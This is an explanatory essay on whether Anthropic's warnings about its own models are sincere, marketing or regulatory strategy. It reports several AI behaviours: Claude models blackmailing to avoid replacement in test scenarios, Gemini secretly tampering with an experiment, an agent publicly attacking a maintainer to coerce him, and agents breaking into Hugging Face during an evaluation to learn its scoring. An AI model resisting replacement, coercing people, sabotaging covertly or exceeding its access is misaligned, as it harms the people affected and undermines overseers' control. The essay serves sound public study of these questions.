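# Are Anthropic's Warnings About Its Own AI Marketing or Fear-Mongering?

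## What exactly are the critics accusing Anthropic of?

Anthropic is an American company that develops and sells the Claude family of AI models. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2020 because they doubted its commitment to safety, and they started Anthropic the next year, according to Built In's *Anthropic*. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors pursue a stated mission alongside stockholders' returns. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) states the mission as "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic also gave a trust of five members, none with a financial interest in the company, the power to choose part of the board and eventually most of it. These arrangements let directors put caution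 ahead of profit, but the company must still satisfy its shareholders. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, and its market value briefly passed $2 trillion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Anthropic regularly publishes alarming findings about its own products. These safety disclosures are public statements that a model behaved badly in tests or has dangerous abilities. Many appear in system cards, the long reports that developers publish with new models to describe their abilities, test results and risks. In the best-known disclosure, from 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a test.

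A company can have public-spirited reasons for publishing bad news about its own models. Buyers learn what a model may do wrong, other developers can look for the same fault, and governments get evidence they could not gather alone. People who find computer security flaws follow a similar custom, warning those who must fix a flaw before publishing the details. But the company can benefit too. Openness can win over cautious customers and attract staff who care about safety, and a flaw that a company reveals itself usually embarrasses it less than one that outsiders find. Most of the dispute about Anthropic is over how much weight to give the public-spirited reasons and the self-interested ones.

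### GPT-2 and the first accusations of hype

The accusation predates both the blackmail story and Anthropic. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all later co-founded Anthropic, helped write the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI released a much smaller version but withheld the full model, its dataset and its training code. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", said it was not sure the decision was right, and ended the post by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

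Many academics were scornful. A day later, Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that language-processing researchers were largely saying the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) reports that the researcher Zachary Lipton suggested withholding it was either futile or a disingenuous media strategy. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same.

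Howard was undecided. He estimated that an outside group would need about $100,000 and at least a couple of months to reproduce the model, so withholding it gave people some time to prepare, which he thought valuable. But it would not stop a foreign government with a propaganda budget, and it would keep the tool from smaller groups who might build defences. His argument is about whether the policy worked and does not address why OpenAI adopted it.

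OpenAI then released larger versions in stages to give researchers and the public time to adapt, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). When it published the full model nine months after the announcement, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI had also withheld the strongest version for most of that period and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, which weakens the lack of observed misuse as evidence against the warning. Still, Clark later conceded part of the critics' case. In a 2024 essay quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), he wrote that people who forecast AI risks "have a poor record" of judging the timing, scale and severity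 of harms. By then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

### The 2023 quarrel over extinction

The accusation came back on a larger scale after the success of ChatGPT, when executives at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source software. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, while Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, sided with Ng.

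LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, Futurism reported. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense, for example by raising their rivals' costs. Hassabis denied in an interview that DeepMind sought this, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal and an adviser to the AI Now Institute, called belief in extinction risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies used to promote their products and strengthen their position. She and others thought this belief also drew attention away from harms such as copyright theft and lost jobs.

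If fear of AI served the industry, one would expect its leaders to spread it. The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's publication on AI and capitalism, checked this in late 2024 by collecting statements from the heads of the largest technology companies. Elon Musk was the only current leader of a big technology firm who explicitly called AI an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. This is good evidence against an industry-wide scheme but much weaker evidence about Anthropic, because a smaller company that competes on its reputation for caution could gain from warnings that would only worry Microsoft's customers.

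### Three separate charges

Critics make three charges against Anthropic, often together, and different evidence is relevant to each. They say that the company stages or exaggerates its findings, that its warnings sell its products, and that it issues the warnings to obtain favourable regulation.

The charge of staging concerns the tests themselves. It would gain support if researchers had built a scenario that left the model almost no other option, run it many times and reported only the most lurid result, or described it to the press in terms the data did not support. It would also gain support if outsiders failed to reproduce the behaviour. Independent replication would count against the charge, as would similar behaviour in other companies' models, full publication of the test materials, or similar incidents in ordinary use. Details of method matter a great deal. In its GPT-2 announcement,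 OpenAI told readers that it had picked the sample texts by hand and that only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics, so readers could discount the samples accordingly. An artificial scenario can also be informative without being misleading, as when engineers overload a model of a bridge, provided that nobody presents the result as what happens under ordinary traffic.

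The charge that warnings sell the product contains two theories. The first is that warnings of danger advertise a model's power, since a model that could bring down a bank must be very capable. (The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term criti-hype for critics who spread such advertising unintentionally.) The second is that a reputation for caution attracts customers, staff and investors who want a trustworthy supplier, which some critics call safety branding. Customers or investors who cited the warnings as a reason to buy would support either theory, while lost contracts and growing public distrust would count against both. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that the approach backfires because a company that voices a fear about itself does worse than one that keeps quiet. But sales figures could at most show that the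 warnings are profitable. To show that Anthropic issues them for that reason, a critic would need more direct evidence of motive, such as internal documents or a pattern of publishing frightening strengths while hiding embarrassing weaknesses.

Evidence for or against the charge of regulatory capture would come from the details of the laws that Anthropic supports. Rules with high fixed costs would favour a rich company over a small one, and rules against open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, would remove a whole class of competitor. Support for either, or private lobbying at odds with public statements, would strengthen the charge. Support for rules that exempt small developers and fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals would weaken it. In his 2024 essay Clark urged people to be "extremely cautious" about giving governments power, because governments seldom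 give it back. This counts against the charge, but a remark in an essay is weak evidence. Some critics find the company's proposals too weak. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that Amodei warns of catastrophe for civilisation and then proposes to begin with laws on transparency. Such mild rules would do little to hold back competitors, but they could help to put off stricter ones.

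A critic can consistently make all three charges, because an exaggerated finding could help with both sales and lobbying. But the charges do not always fit together. A government that believed the warnings might restrict Claude along with its rivals, and a customer who believed them might go elsewhere. Anyone who alleges a single strategy has to explain why Anthropic expects the fear to hurt mostly other companies.

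### Truth, motive and effect

Whether a warning is true, why it was issued and how it affects its audience are separate questions. Critics sometimes doubt Anthropic's motives or manner without disputing the danger. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026, citing its skill at hacking, David Sacks, an investor who headed President Trump's council of technology advisers, said that the world had to take the threat seriously and complained in the next sentence of Anthropic's "history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos of the startup Corridor also accepted that AI hackers were a real danger while mocking the company's "marketing schtick", according to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*.

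A warning can therefore be both true and profitable. It can also be sincere but wrong, as the GPT-2 warning may have been about timing. And it can help a company without anyone intending it to. In 2023, LeCun told Hinton that he was "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to close off AI research, which was a criticism of the effect of Hinton's warnings and didn't question his honesty. Hinton's departure from Google removed one possible motive for his warnings, but it didn't prove he was right about extinction.

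Proof of a commercial motive would therefore be a reason to check a finding more carefully, but would not refute it. Checking matters most when only Anthropic has access to the model and readers must take its word. The same caution applies to the accusers, since LeCun worked for a competitor and Sacks is an investor. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey hostile to the sceptics, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has an ulterior motive.

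The available evidence on sincerity is mostly personal judgement. In an October 2025 post, Sacks accused Clark of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) responded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluding from his long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". An employee of a leading AI company told the Obsolete Newsletter much the same about the industry's founders. Such testimony deserves some weight, but outsiders cannot check it.

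### Who makes which charge

| Critics | Example | Main complaint | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulation advocates and investors | David Sacks | Anthropic uses fear to obtain favourable regulation | Hacking threat real; predictions of catastrophe wrong |
| Rival executives | Yann LeCun, while at Meta | Leading companies want rules that would shut out open models | Extinction fears unfounded |
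| Sceptics of AI's abilities | Academic critics of GPT-2 | Developers exaggerate ordinary progress | Models less capable than the warnings imply |
| AI ethicists | Meredith Whittaker | Warnings promote products and distract from present harms | Present harms real; extinction claims lack evidence |
| Safety advocates | Liron Shapira | Anthropic builds what it warns against | Real and serious |

The groups overlap, and their members disagree among themselves. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces many of the quarrels between AI ethicists and safety researchers to a single disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control. According to the paper, people's views on this also affect how far they assume that those who voice the worry are acting in good faith. A person who thinks the danger is negligible will find it hard to believe that an intelligent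 executive fears it, and will look for a commercial explanation. Much of the suspicion of Anthropic's motives may therefore come from what critics already believed about the technology rather than from anything the company has done.

Safety advocates start from the opposite judgement but also criticize Anthropic. Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried. But he objects, Albergotti reports, that a company with such worries makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build the technology. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published the day before the Nasdaq listing, announced a joint statement making a similar objection. This is a charge of hypocrisy. It depends on the warnings being substantially true, so evidence that Anthropic did not stage its findings would strengthen it.

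## Were the alarming findings staged or exaggerated?

### The blackmail test

The system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 runs to about 120 pages and describes the blackmail in three short paragraphs. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read the company's emails. These implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, to tell the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

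Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also tried blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic wrote that Claude strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to key decision-makers, so the researchers designed the scenario to leave it only blackmail or acceptance of its replacement. The 84% blackmail rate therefore comes from a situation that excluded what the model would usually do. Claude could still have accepted replacement, as a well-behaved model would have. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit", found no sign of them in ordinary use, and concluded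 that its findings did not amount to a major new risk.

The card also reported that Apollo Research, an evaluation company Anthropic had hired, tested an early version of the model and advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed most of Apollo's findings to the early version's excessive obedience to harmful system prompts, which it said it had largely corrected before release. A company that only wanted to frighten people in ways that made its product look powerful would have had little reason to publish that advice.

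Many people heard about the finding without learning how the test was set up. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned that the emails were fictional, but Fortune (2025) described a series of headlines saying that the model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Readers of those headlines could easily have mistaken the test for a real incident.

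### The same test on sixteen models

A month later Anthropic published a fuller study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested versions of the scenario on 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played an agent, a model that acts on its own with tools, and could send emails without human approval. In the main version, the system prompt gave the model the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that the company was turning to a global outlook and would replace the model that day with a system that shared it. In a milder version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities. The researchers ran each model 100 times in each version.

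| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate with replacement threat and conflicting goal | Blackmail rate with replacement threat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% | about 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% | 66% |
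| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% | about 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0% | about 0% |

Two OpenAI models given identical prompts had blackmail rates 65 percentage points apart, which counts against the idea that the scenario dictated the outcome. No model attempted blackmail in a control version with neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. Anthropic also released its code, and outsiders can rerun the test with *Agentic Misalignment*, a version that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains for Inspect, a public evaluation tool.

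But Anthropic also reports in the study that it repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, more likely to misbehave. The emails in the final version implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the rest of the board in time, and that the executive's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers acknowledge that by putting so many relevant facts side by side, they may have led the models to treat the affair as something they were supposed to use. The percentages therefore don't show how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone. They also can't be used to rank the developers, because nobody had searched as hard for prompts that would make Gemini or GPT misbehave.

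In a further experiment, the researchers told Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment and had it decide which before acting. Across 500 runs, it called the situation an evaluation 64.8% of the time and real 21.4% of the time, and otherwise gave no verdict. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. If Claude had been playing along with a scenario it thought was staged, one would expect more blackmail in the runs it called a test. Anthropic suggested that its tests might therefore understate the problem. That inference is shaky because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour, as the researchers admitted, and because they did not control which runs ended in which verdict. Whatever led Claude to call a scenario real in a given run may also have made blackmail more likely.

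### Did the scenario produce the result?

Researchers at AISI made the most careful version of the objection. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan, without checking how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and discovered that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

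Summerfield and colleagues saw a similar fault in the blackmail study. Its scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under heavy pressure, so they argued that it showed models can produce unethical behaviour but revealed little about how often they would. They suspected that many such experiments seemed threatening because of their cover stories. A model told to recommend one dessert might learn that another is better and waver between the two. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, but an experiment in which a model wavers between finishing a task and shutting down has the same structure. They also objected to Anthropic's description of models as "willing to intentionally" take harmful actions, and compared a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly without being one.

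Much of this is right, and it rests largely on facts that Anthropic itself published. The general complaint about missing controls fits the blackmail study less well, since the researchers varied the threat and the conflicting goal separately and also removed both. The study did lack a realistic scenario with an ordinary range of options. Obedience to the prompt also cannot fully explain the results. When the researchers added a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, so it still broke an explicit rule in more than a third of runs.

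The AISI researchers did not accuse anyone of staging results. They thought most people in the field were sincerely worried about powerful AI, and that such worry in a close-knit group makes it easy to read too much into a finding. They asked for stricter methods because they took the danger seriously.

Better evidence that Anthropic designed the test for effect comes from a member of its alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to provide something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). So the critics are correct that the drama was deliberate. That doesn't make the result false, but people repeat a vivid story more than its caveats. Even a defence of the study, the essay *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, described the rates as "remarkably similar" across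 all the developers, when they ranged from roughly zero to 96%.

The essay's main point, that artificial tests can be useful, is still sound. People run stress tests to find failures before they occur in real use, and a single failure is enough to disprove a claim that safety training reliably prevents such behaviour. The blackmail study supports that limited conclusion well. Judging how much to worry about a deployed model would require a study that sampled the situations agents actually meet.

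### Where the behaviour came from

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour or had failed to remove something the model learned from its initial training on huge quantities of text. It concluded that the failure to remove it was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety training consisted of chat conversations in which the model used no tools, and the lessons did not carry over to a model acting on its own. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that the company attributed the behaviour to internet writing that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation.

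This comes close to the critics' comparison with an actor, because it suggests that Claude was continuing a familiar kind of story. The Next Web (2026) answered that the victim of a blackmail letter would hardly care whether it came from a real drive to survive or from a statistical pattern that imitated one. That answer is good enough for anyone deciding what access to give an agent, but it does not justify the more colourful language about models choosing and intending.

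The prompts alone cannot have caused the misbehaviour, because a change in training could remove it. Training on examples in which the model resisted similar temptations only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote those examples so that the responses also reasoned about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test.

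However, a score of zero on this test is only modestly reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar scenarios. Newer models may also recognise the test scenario, since Anthropic published it and the press covered it widely. Anthropic acknowledged that its methods could not yet rule out catastrophic action by Claude.

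In June 2025, Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which any company's model had behaved this way, and it wrote that nothing in its research suggested that models tended to blackmail people spontaneously. A year later, there was at least one similar case. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected a contribution from an agent running on OpenClaw, a program that gives models broad permissions. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it shows an agent attempting coercion outside a laboratory.

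Lynch and colleagues, including a researcher from AISI, also ran new simulations on newer models. In 11 of 20 runs of one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with an AI experiment it objected to, while Claude models that interfered told the team they had done so. The researchers published error ranges and all 240 transcripts from this scenario, and cautioned that they had searched for failures and could not rank the models. This was closer to what the chimpanzee paper had recommended.

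### Mythos, a warning that outsiders could check

When David Sacks complained of Anthropic's scare tactics in April 2026, he cited the blackmail study as part of the pattern, but he took the hacking threat from the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, seriously. One reason to treat the two warnings differently is that the blackmail result depends on how one interprets an invented scene, while other people can check whether a software flaw exists.

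On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced that Mythos had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It offered the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explained that the skills that made the model useful for repairing software would also help attackers if anyone could use it. It also said that the company's formal safety policy had not required it to hold the model back. Because Anthropic had chosen to restrict the model, critics could see the decision as staged.

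Critics quickly questioned Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on just 198 manual reviews, and that many of the flaws were in older software or were impossible to exploit. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, noted that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate (the share of reported flaws that aren't real). She said in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* that withholding the model served the company's image while making it harder for experts to validate its claims. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, thought early outside tests suggested Mythos was little more than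 an older Claude model tuned for a few benchmarks.

Anthropic later supplied the missing false-alarm rate. By then Mythos had reported 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical, and reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as claimed, so about one in ten was a false alarm and more than a quarter were real but overrated. These figures address part of Khlaaf's objection, though they came from the company and included no comparison with other tools. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Schneier (2026) accepted that some of the flaws were dangerous, but he found it odd that almost none had been patched and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

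AISI ran its own tests of Mythos and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, a task that AISI thought would take a human about 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

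The simulations were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders, did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and gave it network access from the start. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems but drew no conclusion about well-defended ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so Anthropic's lead over its main rival was brief.

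How far ahead Mythos was depends on the skill. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, put the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in usage credits, and a search on that scale with older models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it beat earlier tools. But The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that the security firm XBOW found Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, although giving a GPT-5.5 agent more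 time often worked as well for less money.

Anthropic announced more than it had shown evidence for in April, but outsiders confirmed its main claims within weeks. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", which seems fair. The critics had a stronger case when they questioned Anthropic's initial evidence than when they questioned the danger.

### A real break-in, and the cost of disclosure

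In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic could not have staged an incident involving a rival's agents and a real victim. The break-in doesn't validate the blackmail percentages, but it makes the general warning about agents much harder to dismiss as an invention.

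Anthropic's defenders add that accusing it of staging punishes the wrong company. Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed as often as Claude in the 16-model study, but coverage focused on Claude because Anthropic had run the test and published the result. A developer that ran no such test would have avoided those headlines. When the first reports appeared, Fortune called the disclosure transparent and asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. Neither Anthropic's later disclosures nor the silence of any particular rival settles that question, but the backlash clearly gives companies a reason to disclose less. That is also a reason to prefer criticism that companies can answer by publishing more. A company can meet the demands of Khlaaf or of Summerfield and colleagues by publishing error rates, better controls and plainer descriptions, but it can satisfy a critic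 who treats publication itself as proof of a stunt only if it stops publishing.

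## Do the warnings help Anthropic sell its products and shares?

### How a warning could work as an advertisement

Critics who call the warnings marketing usually mean that calling a model dangerous implies that it is capable. Customers can then expect it to manage their own, easier work, engineers will want to help build it, and investors can expect large profits. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

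Lee Vinsel coined the word criti-hype in 2021 to criticize academics and journalists who accepted companies' claims about how powerful their technology was, but called it dangerous instead of beneficial. The newer accusation is slightly different, because the companies make the alarming claims themselves. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Marx adds in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that stories of rogue agents attract press coverage and impress investors.

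Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement, whether or not anyone intends it to sell. He does not say that the danger is invented, and the usual defence that AI executives believe what they say does not rebut his argument. But the argument is about the effects of warnings, so only the behaviour of customers and investors could confirm it. His own research gives some reason to doubt it. He studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies that pay for airtime seem mostly to sell AI as help with ordinary tasks.

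Some dangers are also better evidence of a useful model than others. A model that finds security flaws is probably good at programming, which many customers want, but no customer wants a model disobedient enough to blackmail its employer. The theory therefore fits the Mythos announcement much better than it fits the blackmail test.

### Altman's and Marcus's accusations

Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, made the best-known accusation in April 2026, when he described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing" and compared it to selling bomb shelters. Altman has given similar warnings himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". His accusation may still be true, but it would apply to OpenAI too.

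At least one of Altman's colleagues doubted that fear sells. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and control by a small elite, and that OpenAI's positive message would win over time. Her prediction is weak evidence because she was trying to encourage her sales staff, but she evidently saw Anthropic's message as a weakness that OpenAI could exploit.

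Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of AI companies, described a routine of "scare, hype, release". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he points out that Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release, held meetings in Washington and saw its valuation jump. Two months later, Anthropic added safeguards and began selling the model Claude Fable 5 to the public. Marcus traces the routine back to GPT-2.

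Events did happen in this order, but they fit more than one motive. Anthropic could have released the model because the publicity had served its purpose or because it now had safeguards it trusted. Marcus mocks those safeguards but doesn't show that they failed. Knowing whether defenders used the two months well would be more informative, and the slow patching that Schneier noticed weakens Anthropic's case on that point.

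The delay also cost Anthropic sales, because it could not sell its strongest model to most customers while OpenAI caught up. That cost may have been small if Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve those customers. The company later acknowledged that it had underestimated how much capacity it would need, but this does not show that a shortage caused the delay.

### What the sales figures can and cannot show

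Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's share prospectus. This growth shows that the warnings haven't ruined the business, but not that they built it, because Anthropic's models also improved a great deal over the same years and demand for AI grew across the industry.

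Customers' spending suggests that they mainly value the product. About 83% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from usage-based charges, and existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. A frightening headline might persuade a company to try Claude, but it doesn't explain well why the company would keep using more of it.

Much of the acceleration in Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 seems to have come too early for the Mythos warning to have caused it. Revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, and Anthropic announced Mythos a week into that second quarter. But by mid-April the company had already reported annualised revenue of $30 billion, or $7.5 billion a quarter. Even if Anthropic's accounting inflated the annualised figure by $8 billion, as Dresser claimed, the remaining $22 billion would be $5.5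 billion a quarter, still well above the first quarter's revenue.

The third quarter had even more alarming news. Anthropic ran a television advertisement about the dangers of AI, disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems, and lost a researcher whose public warning reached over 100 million people. But revenue grew by 45%, far more slowly than in the spring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown on Anthropic's models, which had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical use. If alarm drove sales, one would expect growth to have sped up, though two quarters are too few to settle the question.

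The theory of safety branding has better evidence. Gioino reports that Amodei has said the company's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but the company's critics agree with him. The company's reputation for safety also attracts staff. The news site The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left in September 2026, had joined that year because of it.

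Anthropic's caution has also lost it business. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. The dispute is over restrictions on use rather than warnings, so it doesn't directly test whether the warnings help sales, but it does show Anthropic keeping to a position that lost it a major customer.

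### The "hard questions" advertisement

In July 2026, Anthropic aired a commercial about the dangers of AI during a World Cup quarterfinal. It opened with a burning house, followed by surveillance footage of software scanning faces in a crowd. Over a picture of a cemetery, a voice asked, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" The tagline was "There's hope in hard questions", and the company said it was its job to address them. Altman wrote that he had thought the ad was satire. In *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, Landymore (2026) described the company as putting on its most concerned face to convince viewers that it was the good one in its industry.

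Anthropic has used fear of AI in its marketing, in an advertisement it paid to broadcast. The advertisement acknowledged fears that many viewers already had and presented Anthropic as the company that took them seriously. This is safety branding rather than criti-hype, because the advertisement did not boast about what Claude could do. It works only if viewers believe that Anthropic will behave better than its rivals, and the company's disclosures about its own models can support or damage that belief.

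Polls give little sign that the public has been reassured. According to Gallup, Americans have become less trusting of the way businesses use AI, and the share of adults under 30 who consider the technology more harmful than beneficial rose steeply within a year to nearly half. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only sometimes or rarely. But use of AI kept rising, so distrust does not necessarily stop people from buying. These results concern AI in general, so they do not show whether Anthropic's warnings make people more or less likely to pay for Claude. Measuring that would require an experiment in which some buyers saw the warnings and others did not.

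### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, the S-1, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that its risk factors section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models were getting better at evading oversight, and that its own models had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It also warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

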